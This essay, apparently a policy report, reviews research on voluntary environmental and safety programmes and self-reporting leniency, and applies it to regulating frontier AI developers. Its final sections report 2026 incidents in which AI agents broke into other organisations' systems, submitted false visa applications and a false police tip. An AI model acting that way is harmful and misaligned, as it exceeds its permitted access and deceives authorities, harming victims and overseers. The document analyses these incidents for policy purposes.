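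Among the firms that joined, 42 per cent had faced an enforcement action during 1989 and 1990, compared with 10 per cent of those that stayed out. The firms that joined were also much larger, which explains part of the gap. With size and other characteristics held constant, a recent enforcement action still made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Innes and Sam infer that firms joined partly in the hope of facing less enforcement.

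Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had made a facility 26 per cent less likely to be inspected in a given year, and 44 per cent less likely to face an enforcement action, than it would have been without the programme. The EPA had said that the programme was "enforcement neutral" and that participants would get no relief. The share of participants' facilities that faced an enforcement action in a year still rose, from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent, but the share rose faster among non-participants' facilities, from 6.1 to 10.6 per cent.

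Participants' pollution fell too. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut participants' emissions by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level, with most of the cut coming in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the cut at less than 19 per cent. Innes and Sam acknowledge a 2007 paper in which Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected every firm.

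The dispute is partly about whether firms had an incentive to join 33/50. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) treat it as a programme that offered no specific incentive, in which case it would be surprising if it had achieved much. Innes and Sam think that inspectors supplied an unofficial one. If they are right, firms were partly responding to the ordinary threat of inspection, so 33/50 was less voluntary than it looked and might have achieved less without that threat.

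Cleaner facilities get fewer inspections, but Innes and Sam estimate that this accounts for only about a further 6 per cent reduction. The main fall in enforcement was separate from any effect of lower emissions, so regulators seem to have rewarded membership itself.

Fewer inspections can't explain much of the fall in enforcement actions, though. Neighbours and environmental groups also report problems, so facilities faced an enforcement action in 6.6 per cent of the years without an inspection, compared with 8.6 per cent of the years with one. If inspectors visit 30 per cent of facilities a year, roughly the rate in the data, cutting visits by 26 per cent would reduce enforcement actions by only about 2 per cent. The true figure may be higher because visits can lead to action in a later year, but it is unlikely to approach 44 per cent. Most of the fall must have come from fewer violations,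 more lenient treatment of known violations, or the tendency of facilities to improve after a bad period without any intervention.

Innes and Sam tested whether hidden differences between joiners and non-joiners explained the falls in inspections and enforcement, and found no evidence that they did. They did find such differences for pollution and corrected for them. These tests rely on assumptions about the shape of the data, so an experiment would be more convincing. The study also measures emissions, most of which were legal, rather than violations. It is therefore good evidence that cooperation reduced enforcement, but weaker evidence about why.

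### Telling the good firms from the bad

The selection effect that misleads researchers can help an agency choose which firms to inspect. Suppose the agency in the opening example can inspect 50 of the 100 firms each year. On average, it should find 3 violators if it picks firms at random and 4.2 if it picks only firms outside the programme, even though the programme has no effect.

If joining guarantees freedom from inspection, this works only until the other 40 careless firms realise it and join as well. The joiners' rate then rises to 6.4 per cent, and inspectors visit only the ten careful firms left outside. Membership is useful information only if joining is more burdensome for careless firms than for careful ones.

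Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied a programme with burdens of this kind. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, begun in 1995, the agency can reduce or waive the penalty for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it. The company must also check its own compliance systematically from then on, which costs money, and admitting a violation is risky because the agency might suspect others. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that had come forward, but another said he would be more suspicious.

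The researchers matched each facility that reported itself with facilities that did not but were in the same narrow industry and had identical counts of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The resulting sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. The researchers followed each facility from two years before the report to up to five years after it.

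The study measured whether the companies had become more careful by counting accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, which should be less frequent at a company that checks its equipment. After they came forward, self-reporting facilities had 20 per cent fewer releases than the matched group, or 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an average of 1.7 in the sample before. Inspections fell by 17 per cent.

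These averages hide a large difference between facilities with and without recent violations. Facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year they reported or the two years before had 23 per cent fewer accidental releases and 23 per cent fewer inspections than similar facilities that did not report. Those with a recent violation showed no clear improvement, and inspectors did not visit them any less. Inspectors therefore cut back their visits only where companies had improved, although no official rule required this.

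In the published version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011) reached a similar overall conclusion. They found that self-reporting facilities also improved their compliance with the law, and they judged that the relief from inspection "was warranted".

The matching is careful, and the two groups were following similar trends before the reports, but an unrecorded change could still explain the result. A plant that hires a better safety manager might start reporting its violations and also have fewer leaks. The report would then be a sign of the improvement rather than its cause. That distinction doesn't matter to an inspector who is only choosing where to go next, but it is crucial to a government deciding whether to press more companies into such a programme, because pressing a badly run plant to file a report would not give it a better manager.

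The figures on accidental releases were also self-reported by the facilities, like the emissions in the 33/50 study. A company that had just promised to police itself might record leaks more diligently, which would make the true improvement larger than 20 per cent, or it might underreport them to look clean, which would make the true improvement smaller.

Most of the violations that companies reported were minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that more than 90 per cent concerned reporting and record-keeping. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. The results are therefore probably weak evidence of how companies handle their worst problems.

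### Keeping the promise to self-regulate

Only some of the facilities improved after promising to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which companies kept that promise. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary deterrence.

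Their study covered hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, it found that regulators got better results by monitoring companies than by warning them. This is a problem for the policy of rewarding cooperation with fewer inspections, because if a company keeps its promise only while it is watched, an agency that stops watching removes its reason to comply. The two results are compatible if regulators reduced inspections without ending them, as the 17 per cent fall suggests. A regulator that read only the first study might cut inspections much further.

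Checking one's own compliance without promising the regulator anything may achieve less. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that environmental audits at manufacturing plants in Michigan had no significant long-run effect on either compliance or the chance of an inspection. Plants with poor records were less likely to conduct audits, so the decision to audit and the outcomes were modelled together. Otherwise, the better plants would have made auditing look effective.

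The results for voluntary environmental programmes in general are worse. Toffel and Short report that Darnall and Sides (2008), a meta-analysis pooling earlier studies, found that participants improved no more than non-participants and that most programmes lacked even basic monitoring and performance standards. A pooled result can hide a few effective programmes, and Toffel and Short cite several studies in which programmes with outside monitoring or certification did improve performance. But a government that announces a new programme without monitoring should expect participants to improve no more than non-participants.

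### Emissions and accidents in the chemical industry

Of these programmes, Responsible Care most resembles an agreement among frontier developers. The American chemical industry's trade association launched it in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to accept codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the programme's early years, the association did not independently verify compliance or punish companies that fell short.

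King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved more slowly on toxic emissions than other chemical companies over the programme's first years. They suggest that companies could gain the reputation of membership without doing the work, because nobody would expel them. The selection problem may affect this comparison, since companies with worse prospects for cutting pollution may have had more reason to want that reputation.

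Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and adjusted more thoroughly for which firms chose to join. Their results were even less favourable. Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care polluted 15.9 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not.

The same two researchers then studied accidents over the same period in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) and found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent, nearly the opposite of their earlier result.

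Both results could be right. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, kill its workers and bring bad publicity to the whole industry, so members had good reasons to share what they knew about preventing one. Extra emissions within the legal limit do a company little harm. If this explanation is correct, self-regulation works best on the harms that companies already want to avoid, and companies can neglect the others. The statistical adjustment may also have worked better for one outcome than for the other. Accidents are much rarer than emissions, so estimates of them are less certain.

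Responsible Care had good results on accidents but poor results on pollution, so measuring only one of them would give a misleading picture of the program.

### Advice compared with inspection

Most of these studies compare joining a programme with not joining it. A government choosing between cooperation and coercion needs to know how the two compare, but Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) note that relatively little research has tested this. One reason is that most agencies combine them.

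Pollution research shows that coercion has an effect of its own. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that US manufacturing plants cut their air emissions by 15 per cent on average after a Clean Air Act inspection. About 20,000 of these inspections take place each year. Shimshack and Ward (2007) found that many plants already below their legal limits cut their discharges further when regulators fined someone else. So if a voluntary programme leads an agency to issue fewer fines, plants that never joined the programme may pollute more.

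Workplace safety allows a more direct comparison because American states both advise employers and inspect them. An employer can ask for a consultation, in which a government adviser looks for hazards and explains how to fix them but cannot impose a fine. An inspector can also arrive uninvited and issue a citation. Washington State's records let researchers compare injury claims after each kind of visit.

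Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003) found that claims fell more at employers that had received an enforcement inspection than at those with no visit, but found no such association for consultation. Foley and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2008. Enforcement was again followed by fewer injuries, while the results for consultation were less clear. Consultation may still help, since a modest benefit is hard to detect.

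Consultations and inspections reach different workplaces, in ways that would make inspection look better than advice. Employers choose to ask for a consultation, and the ones that do may already be careful, with few injuries left to prevent. Inspectors tend to go where injuries have been frequent, and injury rates at such places often fall even without an inspection. The Washington researchers adjusted for employers' past claims and industries, but such adjustments never account for every difference.

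The best answer to this problem comes from California, whose safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

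Inspections were assigned at random, so neither employers' carefulness nor recent bad luck can explain the result. The study did not randomly assign consultations, so it does not show how well they would have done. But it shows that the benefit of inspection found in Washington is unlikely to be entirely a selection effect.

Inspections may work mainly because of the penalties that can follow. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on workplace safety enforcement and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. This comparison might overstate the effect of penalties, because inspectors penalize workplaces with more violations, which also have more room to improve. Still, the finding is discouraging for schemes in which officials visit, find problems and leave the company to deal with them.

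The Californian inspectors were enforcing preventive duties, so they did not wait for an accident before acting. The comparison with consultation therefore favours compulsion over agreement, but it gives no reason to prefer enforcement after harm.

### Fewer violations, less attention or more leniency

When the findings are grouped by what declined (violations, the regulator's attention, or the share of violations it punished), they look rather different from a general conclusion that cooperation "works".

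| Programme | Violations or harm | Regulator's attention | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 pledges | Emissions fell, though researchers dispute it | Inspections 26 per cent less likely | Could explain part of the 44 per cent fall in enforcement actions |
| EPA Audit Policy | Accidental releases fell 20 per cent, with no clear change at facilities with poor records | Inspections fell 17 per cent | Lower penalties are part of the offer |
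| Environmental audits in Michigan | No lasting change in compliance | No lasting change in inspections | Not measured |
| Responsible Care | Pollution rose, accidents fell | Not measured | Not measured |
| Consultation in Washington State | No clear fall in injury claims | Not measured | The adviser cannot impose a fine |

Cooperation led to less enforcement in the two programmes where companies had dealt directly with the regulator and researchers looked for this effect. In the Audit Policy study, the relief went to facilities that had improved, which is good reason to think it was mostly deserved. The evidence for that is weaker in the 33/50 study, because participants got more relief than their lower emissions would explain.

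Fewer inspections can also improve a company's official record without improving its behaviour. The studies by Innes and Sam and by Toffel and Short largely avoid this problem because they measure emissions and leaks, which companies must report to a public register whether or not they are inspected.

No study in the table measures leniency separately. That would require records of what the regulator found at each company and chose not to punish, which agencies rarely keep in a form researchers can use.

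### What carries over to frontier AI

A frontier developer's agreement with CAISI most resembles a workplace consultation, because the officials can advise but not punish. The Washington results suggest that the benefits will be modest at best. But a small employer often knows how to fix a hazard and has not bothered, whereas a developer may not know that its model has a dangerous ability until government testers find it. Advice could therefore help developers more than it helps small employers.

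The reward that drew companies into 33/50 is largely unavailable to frontier AI developers. The EPA ran the programme and also took part in inspections, so it could inspect members less often. CAISI conducts no compulsory inspections that it could reduce, and the bodies that could punish a developer, such as the FTC and state attorneys general, have made no promises about developers that cooperate. A developer may still hope that cooperating will lead to less enforcement. If it does, the public will need to know whether officials had checked that the developer's safety had improved.

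The poor results for companies with bad records are probably the finding that applies most widely. They appeared in both of the Audit Policy studies, and in any industry, signing an agreement does not give a company the will or skill to follow rules. But no frontier AI developer yet has a compliance record long enough to sort by, because the state laws are new. The scores for keeping the 2023 White House promises are a possible substitute, but they measure what companies published.

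A bigger obstacle is that only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas Innes and Sam had data on 319 firms. Suppose nine out of ten developers join a programme, and the one that stays out has the worst safety record. Even if the programme did nothing, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the worst performer would be the one outside. No statistical method can give a more confident answer from that comparison, however good the data on each company.

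Having equal numbers of developers inside and outside the programme would not help much, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose there were five developers in each group, and each developer outside the programme had one serious incident a year. If the programme reduced incidents by 20 per cent, the size of the effect that Toffel and Short found for leaks, researchers would need about 350 incidents in the group outside to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 70 years.

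Pollution researchers also had an agreed measure. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals, in pounds, to the public Toxics Release Inventory. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Researchers could count break-ins by AI agents, dangerous abilities that testers find, or late incident reports, but a programme might improve one of these while another got worse, just as Responsible Care's effects on accidents and pollution diverged. Developers probably have the strongest reasons to prevent incidents that embarrass them in public. They may be less careful about less visible problems, such as a gradual weakening of their internal security.

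These studies are all of limited use for judging irreversible harm, because they measure averages over many small events, like leaks and injuries, from which a company and its neighbours usually recover. A 20 per cent reduction in such events is a clear gain, but the same reduction in the risk of a disaster that must not happen even once would still leave 80 per cent of that risk. The accident study of Responsible Care is the most relevant, since it concerns rarer and more serious events. It is also the most encouraging about voluntary action, though chemical companies had seen Bhopal and knew what they were trying to prevent.

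### Data for a real test

Because there are few companies to study but each releases several models a year, researchers could study models instead. With the developers' agreement, the agency could give every new model a basic examination, then randomly choose half for a longer one and meet with the developer afterward to discuss fixes. Some months after release, separate testers who did not know which models had received the extra attention would look for flaws in all of them.

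This design compares models from the same company, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. It also gives researchers more to count. If testers found an average of 10 flaws per model in 20 ordinary models and 8 per model in 20 models given the longer examination, the totals would be 200 and 160. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 28 trials if the flaws were independent. Flaws often share a cause, so a real study would need more models or a bigger effect. Also, if a developer applied lessons from one model to all the others, the two groups would look alike even though the programme had helped.

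The lottery would be fair as well as informative. California's safety agency could randomise inspections because it had too few inspectors to visit every dangerous workplace, and CAISI's budget is likewise too small to examine every model in depth.

To learn about enforcement as well as flaws, researchers would need a record that starts before any incident. For each developer it should include:

- the date of each agreement, what access it gave and what the developer had been doing already
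- each problem that testers found, and whether the developer fixed it before release
- incidents at all developers, including those outside the programme, under a single definition
- each request for information, investigation and penalty, and each case that officials dropped, with the reason

The third item has to be compulsory, or the most secretive developer will seem to be the safest. New York's reporting duty is a start, but it won't reveal incidents that a developer failed to notice. An independent team could estimate how many are missed by searching a random sample of each developer's logs and checking how many of the incidents it found had been officially reported. If the developer had reported 15 of the 20 incidents the team found, the reports would be catching about three quarters. Researchers could then tell a fall in incidents from a fall in detection, which none of the pollution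 studies could do for violations.

The fourth item is the only way to measure leniency, but it is also the one officials are least likely to volunteer, because it would reveal whom they had let off. A law could require agencies to give it to researchers after a few years with company names removed, although there are so few developers that most readers would guess the names. CAISI would also have to resume publishing its research, because even a large improvement in the models it tests would now leave no public evidence.

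## Leniency for companies that report their own failures

A developer often learns of its models' failures before anyone else does, but reporting one may bring a penalty for something nobody else would have found. Many regulators therefore reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures. The EPA does this under its Audit Policy, and Toffel and Short found fewer toxic leaks at facilities that used the policy. In a simple case, economists can calculate exactly how large the reduction should be.

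### The price of a confession

Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the regulator catches one violator in five. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay $2 million. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that the regulator can charge $2 million to any company that reports itself without making violations more attractive. Breaking the rule costs $2 million on average either way. In general, if p is the chance of detection and F the fine, the charge for a company that reports itself is

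r = p × F.

The regulator saves the cost of finding the companies that confess. Suppose it oversees 1,000 companies, 100 of which have broken the rule, and each examination costs $50,000. To catch a fifth of the violators, it has to examine a fifth of the companies, or 200, which costs $10 million. If all 100 violators confess, it examines a fifth of the other 900, which costs $9 million.

The regulator must keep examining the 900 companies, even though all of them are now innocent. If it halved the number of examinations, which might seem reasonable when every result is clean, silence would cost a violator only $1 million on average, and nobody would pay $2 million to confess.

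The saving is larger when the authorities know about the harm but not who caused it. A confession then ends the search, as OpenAI's did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should be large for a company that confesses early and small for one that waits until investigators have strong evidence. If the evidence has raised the chance of being caught to 80 per cent, the right charge is $8 million. Early reports can also limit the damage. A hospital that learns an AI agent has been in its network can fix the vulnerability that let it in before someone else uses it.

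Some violators will decline the offer. A company that knows its chance of being caught is only 5 per cent expects to pay $0.5 million on average if it stays silent, so it won't confess for $2 million. Offering every company the same reduced fine mostly attracts those that were fairly likely to be caught anyway.

Reports also take work to process. In the example, each report saves $10,000 in expected examination costs. But the regulator has to handle every violator's case instead of one in five, so the scheme saves money only if handling a case costs less than $12,500. For minor violations, it may be better not to ask for reports.

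### When a company would rather not know

Unlike a driver who hits a parked car, a developer running thousands of AI agents may not know that one of them has entered someone else's computer, and finding out takes money and staff.

Suppose a company is sure it has broken a rule somewhere, but would have to spend $0.5 million to find out where. If it doesn't look, it expects to pay $2 million. If it looks and reports the violation, it pays $2.5 million, including the search. Looking would save the company money only if the regulator charged less than $1.5 million for a reported violation.

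Most companies will be less sure than this. If v is the chance that there is a violation to find, not looking costs v × $2 million, while looking costs $0.5 million plus v × r. Looking is cheaper only if, in millions of dollars,

r < 2 − 0.5/v.

If the chance of a violation is 50%, the charge has to be below $1 million. At 25%, a company that looks for violations only breaks even, even with a full amnesty. At less than 25%, no discount is enough, and the regulator would have to pay companies to look.

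Deep penalty discounts also weaken deterrence. A company that would have searched its records anyway now pays less than $1 million for a violation that used to cost it $2 million.

The other solution is to leave the charge at $2 million and punish companies that fail to look for violations. With an even chance of a violation, looking and reporting costs $1.5 million on average. Not looking costs more on average if the regulator imposes a fine above $15 million when it catches a violation at a company that never looked. Deterrence is then as strong as before, but somebody has to decide what counts as a proper search.

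### Liability that discourages monitoring

Monitoring staff costs a company money and, as *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) pointed out, can also make the company more likely to be punished. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they are also evidence against the firm when fraud happens anyway.

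In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. The firm would then expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it does not monitor. A larger fine discourages monitoring further, because monitoring adds half a fine to what the firm expects to pay.

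Monitoring can also reduce a firm's expected fines by less than the harm it prevents. Suppose it cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in three. The firm then expects two thirds of a fine instead of one. If each offence does $1 million of harm and the fine is $3 million, monitoring prevents $3 million of harm but saves the firm only $1 million. A firm considering only its own costs would therefore turn down a $2 million monitoring system, even though the system would prevent more harm than it cost.

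Arlen and Kraakman propose combining a duty to monitor with a lower fine for firms that carry it out. In the first example, where each offence causes $1 million of harm, a firm that failed to monitor would pay $5 million for each detected offence, and a firm that monitored properly would pay $2 million. Without monitoring, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × $5 million = $5 million. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × $2 million = $3 million. It will therefore spend up to $2 million on monitoring, which equals the harm that monitoring prevents.

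Letting the careful firm off completely would also encourage monitoring, but the firm would then pay nothing for the three offences that still happen, and a dangerous line of business would look more profitable than it is.

The firm also needs a reason to report what it finds. Reporting an offence it has discovered costs $2 million. If the government has a 30 per cent chance of finding the offence by itself, the expected cost of hiding it is 30 per cent of $5 million, or $1.5 million, so the firm stays silent. The fine for concealment has to be more than $6.7 million for reporting to cost the firm less than hiding.

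Some American states made auditing safer for companies by letting them keep their environmental audits out of court. At least 18 had such a privilege by the end of 1996. Arlen and Kraakman object that it also stops the authorities from using the findings against the employees responsible. A similar privilege for AI test results would hide some of the best evidence from victims.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution relies on courts knowing what good monitoring looks like. Firms monitor too little if the standard is too low and waste money if it is too high. Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty to monitor is usually better than none, since ordinary strict liability may produce no monitoring at all.

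### Tests as evidence of what a developer knew

The employees in these examples behave better because they fear punishment. Monitoring AI instead helps by letting the developer stop or fix the model. But the company faces the same problem if testing prevents some accidents and leaves evidence about those it doesn't prevent.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage. If the developer never tests for the danger, victims have a 20 per cent chance of proving it was careless, so it expects to pay $2 million. Testing and partly fixing the model would halve the chance of an accident. But the test report would show that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which might raise the victims' chance of winning to 60 per cent. The developer would then expect to pay $3 million, so its lawyers would have a reason to advise against testing, even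 though testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

A duty to test changes this calculation. If skipping the test is strong evidence of carelessness, and victims of an untested model win 80 per cent of the time, the developer faces $8 million in expected damages from releasing the model untested. The developer would then pay up to $5 million for the test.

Developers already test their models for commercial reasons, so the perverse effect is probably strongest where a search has no commercial use, such as checking months of old logs for any agent that left its test environment. A developer worried about lawsuits could also keep fewer logs, so a duty to search is of little use without a duty to keep records.

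### What leniency did to cartels

The best-known leniency programmes deal with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member that confesses, if it meets certain conditions.

It is hard to tell whether leniency works because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authorities find 10 a year. If leniency doubles the chance of detection, they find 20. If that deters companies and the number of cartels falls to 40, the authorities find only 8. So if a programme improves both detection and deterrence, discoveries should rise and then fall below their old level.

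Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model based on this kind of reasoning and applied it to all US cartel cases brought over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence, but the evidence is indirect because something else could have changed the number of cartels at the same time. In a 2009 study of the European Union's first leniency programme, Steffen Brenner found no clear evidence that it made collusion harder. His data ended in 2003, too soon to capture much of the effect of a major reform in 2002.

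In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe cartels that might stay hidden in real markets. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009), participants could form cartels under different rules. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Leniency deterred more cartels, but the remaining ones became more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the experimenters paid participants to report.

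Companies can also game a leniency programme. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows in theory that a company colluding in several products may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a less valuable product and confess to it, to reduce the chance of conviction in the others. A developer could similarly report a string of harmless incidents to seem candid about everything. Counting reports would reward this, so a regulator should look at what the reports contain.

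A cartel member confesses partly because another member might do so first. Leniency may work less well for an AI developer acting alone, which has no accomplice to fear, but employees and victims can also report it. In the European Union, staff of AI companies can send anonymous reports through a secure inbox that lets the AI Office ask them further questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an insider will talk, on top of the regulator's 20 per cent chance of detection, its total chance of being caught is 44 per cent. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $4.4 million, compared with $2 million for confessing.

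### Disclosure to securities and anti-bribery enforcers

Companies accused of misstating their accounts or bribing foreign officials usually have no rival that might go to the prosecutor first, so their experience may be a better guide, though it is less encouraging. Rebecca Files (2012) studied American companies that had to correct their published accounts. Those that cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were more likely to face a sanction, perhaps because they helped the agency build its case. But the SEC appeared to reward cooperation and frank disclosure with smaller monetary penalties.

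Bruce Hinchey (2011) compared a few dozen foreign-bribery cases and found that companies that had reported themselves paid more, relative to the bribes, than companies that had not. This may be partly a selection effect, since a company might report itself only when the case is serious or when it expects to be caught. The sample also left out companies that had reported themselves and escaped punishment. In 2017 the Justice Department made its offer of leniency clearer by adopting a presumption against prosecuting companies that disclose bribery, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. These companies still have to give up the profits from the bribery.

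These studies compare companies that confessed with companies that were caught, so even a large discount would not show that confessing saves a company money. A company deciding whether to confess compares that with staying silent, which may cost nothing. If companies that confess pay $6 million and those caught pay $10 million, the discount is 40 per cent. But if the chance of being caught is one in five, staying silent costs $2 million on average, a third of the cost of confessing. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small for this reason.

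### Southwest Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration

Penalty reductions can also be too generous. The US airline safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a disclosure programme under which an airline can avoid a fine if it reports its own violation, stops it and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on some of its Boeing 737s. The FAA later alleged that 46 aircraft had made nearly 60,000 flights without those inspections.

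The programme required Southwest to have stopped the violation, but the airline kept flying the aircraft for about another week, making 1,451 more flights. Inspections eventually found cracks in six of the planes.

The FAA official who supervised Southwest's maintenance did not ground the planes. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, he encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme, which would protect it from a penalty. The inspector general found that the FAA office had become too close to the airline and had repeatedly accepted its disclosures without making sure it had solved the underlying problems. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such safety orders since 1999.

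The case became public in 2008 because two FAA inspectors took it to Congress. The agency then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violation is a single act that is over by the time the company reports it. At Southwest the violation continued after the report, which briefly served as permission to carry on. Leniency should therefore depend on the company having stopped the violation, and someone other than the official who deals with the company every day should check that it has. An AI regulator would need to be at least as strict, because fatigue cracks usually grow over many flights, whereas an AI model with a flaw in its containment could enter another organisation's computers the same day.

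Without a disclosure programme, Southwest might have said nothing in 2007, so the failure was not an argument against having one. But the case also depended on insiders who were willing to go over their managers' heads, and a small AI agency might not have any.

### Who disclosed the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to decide what to disclose without a clear promise of leniency. In the first case, unlike the others, the victim disclosed the incident first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

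On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three organisations, which it had already contacted. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. A week later, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems. OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

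| Incident | Who disclosed it, and to whom | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI later admitted responsibility | Three days after the attack ended, and four days before OpenAI made the connection |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Anthropic told the organisations, then the public on 30 July | Three to four months after the earliest tests |
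| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | Between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it |
| Visa applications and police tip from Anthropic's models | Anthropic told the agencies, and published a report in October | Up to five months after the events |

In most of these cases the developer probably had little reason to fear detection. The Philadelphia police, for instance, might never have traced a false tip to an AI model. Expected fines therefore can't easily explain why a company would admit to such an incident. Anthropic may have worried about leaks, wanted a reputation for candour, or thought it was the right thing to do. These cases don't show that developers generally report what they find, because the table would not include incidents that a company kept to itself.

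Sources disagree about what caused the last delay. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from Turkey's public broadcaster, says Anthropic concealed the police tip for more than two months. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from a Polish radio network, says the company detected the incidents at the end of September. If so, it reported them within about two weeks, and most of the delay came from failing to notice them. The Philadelphia police complained of a delay in both detecting and reporting, which fits RMF24's account better.

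Leniency should depend on whether a company hid an incident or failed to notice it. A company that hides an incident for two months deserves a heavier penalty for concealment. If it didn't notice the incident during that time, it needs a duty to search, because punishing the late report would discourage it from looking for old incidents.

One of the visa applications dated from May and 19 from August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, so nearly all of them came after Anthropic disclosed the earlier break-ins in July. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the applications and let them continue, as Southwest did with its flights. But an official deciding whether to reward the July disclosure would have needed to ask a question similar to the one the FAA failed to ask, namely whether the repairs covered all of the company's tests or only those that had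 gone wrong.

### The duty to report

In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports and warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", RMF24 reported. But it named no penalty and, according to UA.News, no way of monitoring compliance.

A week later the Force's head, Jay Clayton, used the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also wanted dialogue between companies and the government to be "candid and comprehensive". The Force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the Force will review how companies tell the government about breaches and suggest improvements under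 existing powers. Real penalties for failing to report breaches may well need a new law.

Clayton's two aims are in tension unless the government also says what a company gains by coming forward. Anthropic reported itself and received a public rebuke, while a developer that found something similar and said nothing would, so far, have received neither a rebuke nor a fine. The government can correct this by treating prompt reports more leniently or by making reporting mandatory, with a serious penalty for concealment. Either approach encourages reporting, because companies respond to the difference between what happens when they report and what happens when they stay silent.

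No single agency can promise a developer that reporting a failure will cost it less than staying silent. A developer that tells the Force about a break-in may also have to answer to the FTC, which was already investigating the leading developers, and to state attorneys general and the victims. Suppose a developer expects silence to cost it $2 million. Even if the Force charged nothing, the developer would stay quiet if reporting led to $6 million in damages that nobody would otherwise have claimed. Congress dealt with this problem for cartels in 2004 by allowing a company that receives leniency and helps the victims to pay them only the damage it caused, instead of the usual three times that amount.

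The unpublished White House testing framework doesn't fill the gap either. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. Axios also found that the companies involved were largely relying on their memory of the framework's contents.

Some reporting duties are already law:

- California's S.B. 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
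- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours from the time the developer determines that an incident has happened.
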